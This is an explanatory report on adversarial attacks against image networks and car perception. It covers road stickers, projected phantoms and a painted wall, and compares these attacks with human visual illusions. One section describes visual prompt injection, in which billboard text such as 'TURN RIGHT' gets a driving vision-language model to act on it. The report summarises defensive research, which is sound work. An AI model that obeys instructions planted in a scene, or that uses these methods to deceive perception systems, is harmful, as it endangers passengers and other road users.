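*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 attack-resistant networks on that leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table shows the most resistant network on each test, with accuracy in percent. CIFAR-100 pictures are the same tiny size as those in CIFAR-10 but come from 100 classes.

| Test | Largest change per input | Resistant network, attacked | Resistant network, not attacked | Best ordinary network, not attacked |
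|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.3 | 93.6 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.8 | 75.1 | 96.1 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.1 | 78.8 | 91.0 |

An ordinary network has almost no defence against changes this small. In Nakkiran's tests on CIFAR-10, a standard attack made such a network output the attacker's chosen wrong class 99.6% of the time.

Part of the difference between the last two columns comes from comparing networks of different designs. When Bunzel could find an ordinary network of exactly the same design, adversarial training lowered accuracy on normal pictures by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. In Ilyas and colleagues' account, accuracy falls because adversarial training stops a network from using features that help on normal pictures. They also describe cases in which a network could be both perfectly accurate and perfectly resistant,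 so the trade-off may be avoidable. It has been shrinking, as the average accuracy of resistant ImageNet networks on normal pictures rose from 63% for those published in 2019 to 77% for those published in 2024.

Whether the defence is worth its price depends on how common attacks are. Take the ImageNet figures and suppose the ordinary network gets every attacked picture wrong. If attackers alter a share p of the pictures, the two networks do equally well when

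91.0 × (1 − p) = 78.8 × (1 − p) + 62.1 × p,

which gives p = 0.16. The resistant network gets more pictures right only if attackers alter about one in six or more. A car's cameras will meet nothing like that many, and a network that misses more pedestrians on normal days is a poor bargain. The sum leaves out that an attacker can choose the moment when a mistake does most harm.

More computing power will probably not close the gap by itself. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of many sizes on varying numbers of artificial CIFAR-10 pictures. They then fitted a formula for the loss:

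loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, while E stays constant. Their best network, trained on 300 million artificial pictures, reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack. Extending the curve, they predicted that accuracy would level off near 90%. They also estimated that matching people would take about 10³⁰ calculations, roughly a billion times what their best network needed, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

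In a small test, people also scored about 90% on the attacked pictures, because about a tenth of the pictures no longer matched their original labels. A score of 100% is therefore the wrong target for this benchmark. The forecast extrapolates far beyond the networks the researchers trained, and a better training method could change it.

Progress since then has been slow. Sajjad Amini and colleagues set the 75.3% record, also in 2024, by adjusting an already trained network of the same design as Bartoldson's. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks Bartoldson's network first, but the two networks differ by only about a point. According to Bunzel, the newest network on the leaderboard in July 2026 dated from 2024. The tests also allow only tiny changes to each pixel, which Engstrom and colleagues agreed in 2019 are a very small part of what networks ought to withstand.

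### Vision-language models

Large vision-language models are very probably still vulnerable, though there is less evidence about them than about networks that only label pictures. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of research on robustness testing, cites an analysis of software agents built on models that handle both text and images. The analysis found systematic weaknesses under adversarial attack in how the agents connected words to parts of an image and how they used tools.

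Adversarial training, the main defence, is also hard to apply to vision-language models. *Dithering Defense* (2026) uses the example of PaliGemma, which has about 3 billion weights. Its image-processing part is SigLIP, which its developers kept fixed while they trained the rest. Adversarial training would change SigLIP, and the whole model would then need retraining. The paper instead proposes dithering the picture, which reduces the number of brightness levels and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels. Because earlier defences have a poor record, there is reason to wait until this one has faced determined attacks before relying on it.

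Attacks may also transfer more easily between models that reuse a part like SigLIP. Anyone can download SigLIP, calculate its gradient and look for changes that mislead it, and those changes may then mislead the models built around it. The newest commercial models keep their weights private, so an attacker would have to rely on transfer or on many trial queries. Making models larger or more capable is not known to solve the problem, since even models that sort tiny images into ten classes are still not fully resistant.

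The risk to a car depends largely on what the vision-language model controls. In Waymo's design, the model only supplies hints, so an attacker who fooled only that model might remove a useful hint or add a false one, but separate software would still check the car's path.

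## Are human visual illusions the same kind of failure?

Illusions and adversarial examples are related because both mislead by breaking patterns that usually hold in pictures. But a change that makes a network switch its answer usually shifts people's choices by only a few percentage points. People can also learn that a picture has misled them and allow for it, which an ordinary network cannot do.

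### What an illusion is

*The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) defines illusions as gaps between how the world is and how it seems. An ordinary mistake, such as taking a bush for a cyclist in fog, usually disappears on a closer look. An illusion affects most people the same way and persists after they learn the truth. Someone who measures two lines and finds them equal may still see one as longer.

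In the leading account, visual illusions arise from how the visual system interprets ambiguous images. A nearby motorcycle's tail lights can cover the same visual angle as those of a car far ahead, so the image on the retina isn't enough to tell which is there. According to *Influences of orientation on the Ponzo, contrast, and Craik-O'Brien-Cornsweet illusions*, the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz suggested that people use experience to resolve the ambiguity through "unconscious inference". This inference relies on assumptions that are usually true, and an illusion results when one of them is false.

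In the Ponzo illusion, two equal horizontal bars lie one above the other between lines that converge towards the top, like railway tracks, and the upper bar looks longer. *The contribution of linear perspective cues and texture gradients* explains the effect by size constancy, the visual system's adjustment for distance, which keeps a person from seeming to shrink as they walk away. Converging lines normally indicate distance, so the visual system treats the upper bar as farther away and scales it up.

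Altan, Boyaci and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving object size in pictures involves high-level processing*, measured the effect by asking 16 volunteers which of two objects looked larger. When the background was only converging lines, the upper object looked 6% larger than an identical lower one. In a photograph of a road, the far car looked 82% larger than an identical near one. Both effects weakened when the researchers turned the pictures upside down. Turning a picture upside down keeps all its lines and edges but makes the scene unfamiliar, so experience of roads must contribute. Explanations that rely only on nearby lines, such as a misjudged tilt, may still account for part of the effect.

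*When is an illusion not an illusion?* argues against treating the Ponzo effect as a failure, because a line drawing lacks the information about size and distance that a real scene provides. The photograph of the road has more of that information and produced the larger effect. But the cars in it were flat images on a screen, so the volunteers were applying a rule for real roads to a picture.

For motion, take the effect of contrast on speed. Most studies find that a faint pattern seems to move more slowly than a bold one at the same speed. According to *Contrast dependency and prior expectations in human speed perception*, researchers have tested this in simulated views from a driver's seat as well as with simple stripes. A common explanation is the slow-speed prior, an assumption that most things are still or moving slowly. The less reliable the measurement from the eyes, the more the estimate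 leans on the assumption:

estimated speed = measured speed × σₚ² / (σₚ² + σₘ²)

σₘ is the typical error of the measurement, and σₚ is the typical spread of speeds around zero that the observer expects. Suppose σₚ is 10 degrees per second and a pattern moves at 10 degrees per second. If the pattern is bold and σₘ is 2, the estimate is 9.6. If it is faint and σₘ is 5, the estimate drops to 8. *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)* reports that a model with this assumption does better on average with natural input than one without it, and that it also reproduces many known motion illusions. The illusions are the price of being right more often.

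Rideaux and Welchman (2020), in *But Still It Moves*, accept that vision relies on learned regularities but dispute that the brain generally expects things to move slowly. They found that speed and contrast are related in moving natural images, and their tests on people suggest that the brain has learned this relation instead.

### Showing adversarial images to people

Neural networks also learn patterns that usually hold, and Ilyas and colleagues argued that some of these patterns are too faint for people to notice. If people use a few of the same patterns, pictures made to fool networks should sway people too.

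Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested this on 38 people. The photographs showed cats or dogs, spiders or snakes, and broccoli or cabbage. The researchers designed each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, because such perturbations are more likely to fool systems they weren't designed for. They also added a layer to the front of each network that blurred the picture away from its centre, as the eye does. Pixel values changed by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, enough for people to notice but not enough to hide the animal or vegetable.

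Each picture appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions. Ten flashes of a random black-and-white pattern followed, and the person pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". Such a short glimpse leaves the brain little time for recurrent processing, so it works more like the networks in the study, which pass signals through once.

A perturbation might cause mistakes simply by degrading the picture. To check for this, the researchers also added each perturbation upside down, which kept its strength but meant it no longer lined up with the object. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two other networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures, whereas the unflipped attacks succeeded against them 57% to 89% of the time.

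Most people took part with more than one pair of classes, which gives 91 comparisons. People were less accurate on the perturbed pictures than on the originals in 69 comparisons, and less accurate than on the flipped controls in 61. If the perturbation had no special effect, the result for the flipped controls would have been about half of the 91. In a further test, neither answer was correct. For example, a person might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the class the picture had been perturbed towards more often than chance, which a loss of picture quality cannot explain.

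*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appears to be the same experiment, since the group sizes match. People made 4 to 9 percentage points more errors with the perturbation than with the flipped control. When other volunteers judged cats and dogs without a time limit, the error rate was still 13.5% with the perturbation and 8.9% with the control. The paper therefore cautions that part of the original effect may come from perturbations that cover up the features people use to tell a cat from a dog.

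Their other experiments used weaker changes, of 2 to 16 brightness levels, and unlimited viewing. About 390 people in each experiment saw two versions of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given thing. For example, they might have to pick the more cat-like of two almost identical omelettes. On average, people chose the version that the networks favoured about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. They still made few errors when asked what a single perturbed picture showed, so the changes seem to influence people mainly when the question gives them no other basis for choosing.

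Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, instead asked people to guess the label a network had given an image. In their first experiment, the images were odd patterns that the network AlexNet had labelled as familiar objects, such as a pinwheel or a bagel. When people chose between AlexNet's label and a random one, they picked AlexNet's 74% of the time.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement. When people had to choose among all 48 labels, they matched AlexNet on about 10% of pictures, compared with 2% for guessing. None of the 335 people who did this matched it on even half the pictures. Dujmović and colleagues then ran a test in which all four labels suited the picture's most obvious feature. For a glowing orange curve that AlexNet had labelled "volcano",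 the other labels were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement was 49.8% when the other labels were random but 28.5% in this test, against 25% for guessing, because people had mostly been matching colours and simple shapes.

Zhou and Firestone themselves doubted that adversarial images are like illusions. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for a dog. A classifier has to pick a label from its list, so it cannot express the difference between looking like a dog and being one. The volunteers could not express it either.

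### Attacks that fool people too

Attacks influence people much more when they target a network trained to resist attacks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people perturbed pictures for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and insect. At the largest strength, about 20 brightness levels at every point, roughly 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Perturbations of the same size made using an ordinary network hardly affected people.

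Bartoldson and colleagues found something similar when they checked why even people reach only about 90% on the standard test of resistance. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a vision-language model, labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled the team's best network. The researchers judged that 727 of these no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In about 280 of the 727, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, and the rest were too ambiguous to name. There were only three human judges, all from the project, but it is hard to blame the network for getting pictures wrong that they could not identify either.

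It is doubtful that all these people were mistaken. If an attack adds enough bird features to a picture of a frog that most people see a bird, "bird" may be the better description. Elsayed and colleagues avoided this problem because people with unlimited time still generally named the original object. With stronger attacks, the image may have no correct label, so the result is better evidence of which features people and resistant networks share than of human error.

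### Where the likeness breaks down

The two kinds of failure differ on four points that would matter to someone relying on a car's network:

| | Illusions in people | Adversarial examples in ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the effect | Often changes an amount, such as length or speed | Changes the category, often with high confidence |
| More time to look | The illusion usually remains | The same picture gives the same answer |
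| Agreement | Most people see the same thing | An attack on one network may fail on another |
| Correction | A person can measure and allow for the error | The network has no separate check unless engineers add one |

Veerabadran and colleagues give the clearest figures on the size of the effect. With changes of only 2 brightness levels, people chose the version the perturbation favoured on 52% of trials, while a network not used to make the pictures did so on 85.3%.

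Comparing people with the network under direct attack would be unfair, because nobody can calculate the gradient of a human brain. All experiments on people use image changes calculated from networks, and brains may have weaknesses that no one yet knows how to target. Gaziv and colleagues therefore compared people with a second network of the same type, testing both on changes calculated from the first. People still needed a change about twice as strong for the same disruption. This gap is much smaller than the one for ordinary networks, so the size of the effect depends heavily on which network the attacker starts from.

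Elsayed and colleagues found that people resisted their attacks better with more time to look, and they offer two possible explanations. Feedback signals in the brain may protect people, in which case similar feedback might protect networks. Or people with more time may be just as vulnerable, but to different perturbations from those that fool networks that process an image in a single pass. The experiment does not show which is correct. In the experiments of Gaziv and colleagues, by contrast, the effect of the perturbations was about the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

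In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which made two attack-resistant networks give different answers with high confidence. To test whether people agree with each other, they asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. The majority choice of the other people who saw a picture predicted a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time, while each of the four networks tested predicted it about half the time.

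The four scores were bound to average about 50%, because anyone who agrees with one network about such a picture must disagree with the other. It is more informative that people did not side with any one network in particular. A fairer comparison used 17 other resistant networks that had not been used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Resistance to small changes evidently does not make a network categorize pictures as people do. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) starts from the idea that people will also disagree about pictures on the border between a network's categories.

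For driving, the most important difference is that people can correct for an illusion. Knowing about an illusion does not remove it, but a driver who suspects that fog is making the car seem slow can look at the speedometer. An ordinary image classifier produces only an answer and a confidence score, and an attack can make it give a wrong answer with high confidence. A car therefore needs a check outside the network, such as an independent sensor or a comparison with earlier frames.

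### Do human illusions fool networks?

Some networks reproduce human illusions without being trained to. Rideaux and Welchman trained a small network, MotionNet, to report the direction and speed of moving image patches, which they made by sliding pieces of 200 photographs. The network reproduced several human misperceptions of motion. Its training set had equal numbers of clips at each of eight speeds, so the training did not favor slow movement. This supports the view that the structure of natural images is enough to produce such illusions.

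Eiji Watanabe and colleagues reported in 2018 that networks trained to predict what comes next in a video reproduced the motion people see in certain still pictures. In 2021 Sun and Dekel found that networks trained on ImageNet photographs had an illusion-like response to the scintillating grid, in which people see dark spots flash at the crossings. Some illusions therefore seem to arise from learning from natural images and do not require a brain. Ullman points out that we might not want a self-driving car to make the same misjudgements as people.

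Vision-language models are harder to test because the famous illusions are all over the web with their explanations, so a model can give the human answer by recognising the figure. This was hardly an issue in 2023, because the four models in *Grounding Visual Illusions in Language* (2023) mostly did not match human answers.

By December 2024, leading models recognised illusions, and Ullman tested whether they were responding to the picture. He drew look-alikes of ten well-known illusions without the trick, such as two circles that look different in size and are. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini treated most of the look-alikes as illusions, and nearly all of them when the question began with "In the following visual illusion". Five other models did no better overall, because they answered poorly on every kind of picture.

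Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, ran a much larger test on two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with step-by-step reasoning on and off. The test used 300 new drawings of 25 illusions. Each illusion had a version without the parts that cause it and, where possible, a version that should push the answer the other way. The models gave 460,800 answers to questions whose wording ranged from giving a false hint to stating the truth.

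The wording of the question made a large difference. When asked about the physical fact, such as which line is actually longer, Sonnet gave the illusion answer less than 1% of the time, and Haiku gave it 3% of the time with reasoning and 13% without. When Watanabe stated that the lines were equal and asked which one looked longer, those rates rose to between 71% and 89%. This resembles how a person who has measured the lines still sees one as longer.

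This was partly due to the wording, since "even so, which line looks longer?" encourages the model to choose a line. Watanabe therefore also looked at only the answers that chose a side and checked whether they followed the illusion when the drawing was reversed. A model that always answered "top" would score 50%. Sonnet with reasoning scored 85% even after being told the truth, and its answers depended on the drawing for 16 of the 25 illusions. Haiku without reasoning was close to chance. The Ponzo illusion had no consistent effect on Sonnet, although the converging lines in that illusion are among the best-known cues to distance.

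The models also reported illusions that were not there. Three notched discs can make people see a triangle that isn't drawn, but only if the notches face inwards. With the notches facing outwards, the models still reported a triangle 90% to 100% of the time. They gave the illusion answer at similar rates for plain versions of the Fraser spiral, a set of circles that looks like a spiral, and of two figures that seem to move. They evidently based their answers for these figures on the familiar overall shape.

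Watanabe did not test people on the drawings, and both models come from one company. The results also cannot show whether the models give human-like answers because of how they process the picture or because they have learned how people describe such figures. The second possibility is more troubling for driving, because a vision-language model that relies on familiar descriptions could describe a roadworks layout as the usual one when a lane has moved, and it would sound just as sure as when it was right.

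## Can stickers, projections or painted walls fool a car on the road?

Researchers have fooled commercial driver-assistance systems with road stickers and projected images, and a YouTuber has driven a Tesla through a painted wall. Published tests have mostly targeted a single neural network or a driver-assistance system rather than a whole driverless car, and attacks that worked well in the laboratory have often failed on commercial cars. A roadside attack has to fool the network through the car's cameras and keep working as the car approaches.

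### Stickers on signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that a neural network would classify it as a speed limit sign. The stickers resembled graffiti, which most drivers would ignore. The researchers built two networks, one trained on 17 kinds of American sign and the other mainly on German signs, and designed the stickers with full knowledge of each. The networks only identified the sign in a picture and did not control a car.

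They photographed the sign from up to 12 metres away at various angles, then filmed it with a smartphone from a car moving at up to 20 mph. The table shows how often the classifier gave the speed limit the attackers had chosen.

| Alteration | Classifier | Still photographs | Frames filmed from the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster over the whole sign | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
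| Stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

Eykholt and colleagues cropped every picture by hand before giving it to the classifier. With looser, partly random cropping, the stickers made one classifier report the chosen speed limit in 70% of pictures and the other in 60%. The classifiers still gave some wrong answer in at least 90% of the pictures.

On the road, a detector has to find the sign in the whole scene, not in a picture already cropped to it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised that objection within months. Eykholt's team replied that an improved version of their method could fool detectors too. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) put the sticker on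 the camera lens instead, so the attacker doesn't have to alter each sign but does need to reach the car.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest test on commercial cars. It covered four recent models from large brands, all with cameras that read signs and show them to the driver. The researchers used three published methods, including Eykholt's, to make stickers meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign. Because the cars' software is secret, they designed the stickers on two publicly available networks and hoped the stickers would also fool the cars.

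The researchers drove the four cars towards each sign three times, at 5 mph on a rooftop car park in bright sun. The cars recognised every unaltered sign. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack method and network, 28 never worked and two worked all three times, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% when their attacks were transferred between laboratory networks. Both successes were against the stop sign on the same car, and one used Eykholt's method. Another method had fooled a commercial car in its inventors' test but failed on all four cars here.

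Three failures in a row are weak evidence about any single combination, since an attack that works half the time would fail all three times in one case out of eight. But the gap between 51.6% and 6.67% is too large to be chance. The low speed may have helped the cars. At 5 mph, a car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign, compared with about 3 seconds at 35 mph, so it has much longer to detect a sign that the stickers are meant to hide.

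### Markings on the road

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by the Chinese security research group Tencent Keen Security Lab, describes attacks on a Tesla Model S with its automatic steering on. Keen first tried to make the car fail to detect a lane line. Patches around the line worked, but even the smallest effective ones were so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. Keen suspected that Tesla had trained its network on many broken and partly covered lines.

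Adding a lane proved easier. The car treated a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection as a continuation of its own lane and steered into the oncoming one. Tencent Keen Security Lab concluded that the car was steering only by the lanes its cameras detected, and that a car able to recognise an oncoming lane should have ignored the stickers. Tesla replied that this was "not a real-world concern" because the driver could take over at any time. That is a reasonable answer for driver assistance if the driver is watching, but it doesn't apply to a driverless car, where nobody is responsible for taking over.

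Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, tested whether a driver could take over soon enough. They attacked the lane-centring part of OpenPilot, driver-assistance software whose code is public. Their road patch has a pattern that looks like dirt and leaves the real lane lines visible. Because the system limits how fast the steering can turn, fooling the camera for one frame at 45 mph moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. The pattern therefore has to keep fooling the camera as the car drifts and its view of the patch changes.

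The researchers tested the patch in several ways, none of which was a complete attack on a moving car:

- They added the patch digitally to 80 scenes from recorded drives. It pushed the car out of its lane at least 97.5% of the time, in 0.9 seconds or less on average.
- They printed a road and a patch at one-twelfth scale and filmed them with OpenPilot's own camera. The system wanted to steer 24.5 degrees to the left, compared with 0.9 degrees to the right without the patch.
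- In a simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run. The simulated patch was 70 metres long.
- They fed false lane readings into the software of a real Toyota Camry travelling at 28 mph. It hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all 10 runs, and in none of 10 runs without the false readings.

On the recorded drives, a 36-metre patch always worked, while a 12-metre one worked 66% of the time. The attackers knew exactly how OpenPilot worked. Patches designed for one version of its lane network fooled other versions 63% of the time on average. Sato and colleagues could not test whether the patches would fool Tesla's or General Motors' systems.

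The Camry test still shows what can happen after a successful attack. The car's lane departure warning did not sound because it relied on the same false lane readings. Its collision warning sounded in five of the 10 runs, an average of 0.46 seconds before impact, and its automatic emergency braking never activated. Few people could correct the steering in under a second, although the 2.5 seconds that Sato and colleagues allowed drivers to react is generous for someone already holding the wheel.

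### Projected people and signs

A projection needs no calculated pattern. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested what they call phantoms, flat images of real things, on two commercial systems in 2020, a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630 PRO. The Mobileye device warns drivers but doesn't steer or brake.

When the researchers projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a closed road, the Tesla braked from 18 to 14 mph. When they hid a stop sign in an advertisement on a roadside screen for 125 milliseconds, short enough for a driver to miss, the car stopped in the middle of the road. The Mobileye device gave false notifications about phantom signs.

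The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which should not have detected a pedestrian made of light. Nassi and colleagues think it braked because of a "better safe than sorry" policy, in which the car acts on an object even if only the camera detects it. Without such a policy, a car might drive into a real pedestrian whom only its camera had detected.

Nassi and colleagues therefore proposed a detection method that uses only the camera. Four small networks check whether an object's light, surroundings, surface and depth look like those of a real object. In their tests, the four together detected 99.4% of phantoms with no false alarms. They kept Tesla and Mobileye informed of their findings. Tesla has since introduced newer cameras and a newer computer, so the results show how its cars behaved in 2020, not how current ones would.

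### The painted wall

In March 2025 Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, put up a wall painted to look like the road and sky behind it. *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall (Updated)* (George, 2025) reports that a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's older driver-assistance system, drove through the wall, while a Lexus with a lidar system made by Luminar stopped in front of it.

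Critics objected that Autopilot seemed to be off in parts of the video, that Rober had used several takes and that Luminar had promoted the video. Rober had also used basic Autopilot instead of the more advanced *Full Self-Driving*. The first objection mostly fails. Electrek's *Tesla fans expose Tesla’s own shadiness in attempt to defend Autopilot crash* points to footage of Rober switching Autopilot on at about 40 mph. Autopilot switched itself off a fraction of a second before impact, too late for anyone to stop, and the automatic emergency braking did not act. The other objections are fair, since a single staged run with a sensor company's car beside it can demonstrate a failure but can't measure how often it would happen.

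Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the test with *Full Self-Driving* on. *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla's FSD With A Fake Wall* (Dnistran, 2025) reports that a Model Y with Tesla's previous computer and software version 12.5 never detected the wall, and the driver had to brake each time. A Cybertruck with newer cameras, a newer computer and version 13 showed the wall on its screen early and stopped by itself on every run. Because the car, cameras, computer and software all changed together, the test cannot show which change made the difference.

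Cameras can in principle detect such a wall from how fast the picture grows as the car approaches. Suppose a car is 50 metres from the wall, which shows a tree that should be 100 metres from the car. After the car has driven 10 metres, the painted tree looks 25% larger (50/40), while a real one would look only 11% larger (100/90). The painting also has the right perspective from only one position. A system that compares frames can pick up both mismatches. The Cybertruck's success shows that a camera-only car can stop for at least one such wall.

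### Billboards that give orders

An attacker can mislead a vision-language model more simply, by putting words into a scene that the model treats as instructions. This is called visual prompt injection. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that it can bypass safeguards on typed input, because the text arrives through the camera. The attacker needs neither the model's weights nor a special pattern.

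*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) tested a model that received pictures from six cameras around a car and chose from a fixed list of driving actions. The researchers edited pictures of real streets, so no car moved. When told to drive ahead past a billboard reading "TURN RIGHT", the model chose to turn right. When told to drive forward towards a "Road Closed" sign, it chose to drive on. These two examples don't show how often this happens. The paper also describes a protective layer that classified the billboard as irrelevant and kept the chosen action as driving straight.

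The two mistakes are hard to fix together because a car that ignored all writing would miss the closed road, while one that obeyed all writing would follow instructions in advertisements. Human drivers easily tell which writing to obey, mostly from where the words are and what they are printed on.

Evidence on newer models comes from outside driving. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested misleading text on 12 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, with smart glasses and similar devices in mind. The attacks worked best when the model had to make a judgement or give guidance, such as which exit to take or whether there was a danger on a staircase, and driving consists largely of such decisions.

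### Why attacks weaken on the road

An attack designed for one view of a sign also has to work from many others. A stop sign 76 centimetres wide covers about 28 pixels at 50 metres in the 32-pixel-per-degree camera described earlier, and about 115 pixels at 12 metres. A pattern that works at one size can fail at another. Wang and colleagues printed a sign made with Eykholt's method and tested it outdoors on the network it was designed for. The network missed the sign in all frames from 25 to 30 metres, but in only 10% of frames from 5 to 10 metres. Sunlight, shadows and the printer's colours also alter the pattern.

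Cars also remember what they have seen. Wang and colleagues showed their four cars a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four still behaved as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car might notice it. If the car has n separate chances and the attack succeeds with probability h each time, then

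chance of hiding a real sign = hⁿ

chance of planting a false sign = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

With h = 50% and n = 5, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and planting 97%. The real chances are not fully independent, but the measured results follow the same pattern. Eykholt's method hid the stop sign in an average of 57% of frames across all distances, but Wang and colleagues calculated that a car with this kind of memory would miss the sign on only about 7% of approaches.

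Memory cannot fully explain why the attacks failed on commercial cars, because the one car without memory resisted every attack and the one car that the stickers fooled had memory. Differences between the cars' secret networks and the public ones used to design the stickers probably also mattered.

A car whose map includes a stop sign can stop there even if its cameras miss the sign, but the map doesn't help with temporary signs or phantom pedestrians. Other sensors catch only some of these tricks. Lidar can expose a projected pedestrian or a painted wall because it measures the flat surface that the image is on. It can also confirm that an altered sign is there, but it can't read what was originally on it.

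### Why a failed attack is no guarantee

The 6.67% success rate is an average over very different cars. On the vulnerable model, two of the six attacks on stop sign recognition worked every time, and Wang and colleagues reported this to the manufacturer. Their commercial tests covered only hiding real signs, but planting false ones is easier, as the formula shows. In their calculations, one method for planting a false stop sign succeeded 64% of the time against networks it had not been designed for.

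Backups fail together when they depend on the same signal, as the Camry's lane departure warning did. Separate sensors avoid that problem, but attackers can target them too. Wang and colleagues cite published work on spoofing cameras, lidar and radar by sending them false signals, and on jamming them by drowning out the real ones. Lidar calculates distance from the time a laser pulse takes to return, so a false pulse can create an obstacle that isn't there. If an echo seems to arrive 100 nanoseconds early, the object appears 15 metres too close. A false radio echo could mislead radar in a similar way.

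If a car has several kinds of sensor, an attacker may have to deceive them consistently and at the same moment while the car is moving, which is much harder than putting up a poster. But an attacker who only wants the car to brake may need to deceive just one sensor, if the car brakes whenever its sensors disagree.

### Pranks that would fool people too

Many ways of misleading a car would also mislead a driver, such as stealing a stop sign, turning a direction sign round, painting a false lane or putting a dummy in the road. In 1996 three teenagers died in Florida at a junction with a missing stop sign. A jury convicted three people of manslaughter over the missing sign, but an appeal court later overturned the convictions. A car with the sign on its map would have been safer there than a driver who did not know the road.

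A convincing tunnel painted on a rock face might also fool a driver who was not expecting it. Neither George nor Dnistran describes a run with a driver who did not know about the wall, so the wall tests compare cars only with each other. A fair comparison with people would show unsuspecting drivers the same decoy, perhaps in a simulator.

Some attacks exploit weaknesses that people don't share. Stickers can make a car misread a stop sign as a speed limit sign, while any human driver would still stop. Stray marks at an intersection or a billboard with the words "turn right" can also mislead a car. One design could work on thousands of cars that run the same software.

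In San Francisco in 2023, activists immobilised driverless Waymo and Cruise cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The stopped cars blocked traffic, but stopping was safer than driving on.

### Whether anyone has crashed

There appears to be no public record of a crash caused by a deliberate adversarial attack on a car's perception. In 2019, Tesla told Tencent Keen Security Lab that the weaknesses in the lab's report had never affected a customer. At about the same time, the abstract of *Phantom of the ADAS* described earlier kinds of attack as not yet seen outside research. Both statements are old, and Tesla's covered only its own cars.

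The lack of recorded cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A projection or a hacked billboard leaves nothing at the scene, and an investigator might mistake a few stickers on a sign for graffiti. Electrek also reports that Tesla has had the important details removed from nearly all the crash reports it files with the American road safety regulator. Still, the simplest explanation is that attackers have had little reason to bother, since taking down the sign is a more reliable way to cause a crash.

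## What do drivers fail to see, and what do automated cars get wrong?

Drivers often crash because they fail to notice something in plain view. Driverless cars monitor every direction all the time, but in several of their best-documented failures, the software detected what mattered and then misjudged what it meant or what to do about it. Driver-assistance systems still make the more basic mistake of running into vehicles stopped in their lane.

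### Looking without seeing

Crash investigators use the phrase "looked but failed to see" when a driver looked towards another road user, had a clear view and still drove into their path. Drivers point their sharp central vision where they expect danger.

In 1998 Mikko Räsänen and Heikki Summala described 188 collisions between cars and bicycles in Finland. In the most common kind, a driver was turning right while a cyclist approached from the right on a cycle path. Drivers making that turn look left, because the cars that could hit them come from there. Only 11% of the drivers in these collisions noticed the cyclist before the impact. Most of the cyclists noticed the car, and nearly all of those who did expected it to give way.

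People can also miss things straight in front of them. Kristen Pammer and colleagues (2018) showed 56 people photographs of road scenes and asked whether each scene was safe. The last photograph contained an extra vehicle, either a motorcycle or a taxi. Among people shown the motorcycle, 65% missed it, compared with 31% of those shown the taxi. Drivers meet few motorcycles, which may be why they filter them out.

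Distraction takes the eyes off the road altogether. Thomas Dingus and colleagues (2016) used cameras in the cars of more than 3,500 American volunteers and analysed 905 crashes. The drivers were doing something distracting for just over half of their driving time, and doing so roughly doubled their risk of a crash. Texting on a handheld phone multiplied the risk by about 6, and dialling by about 12.

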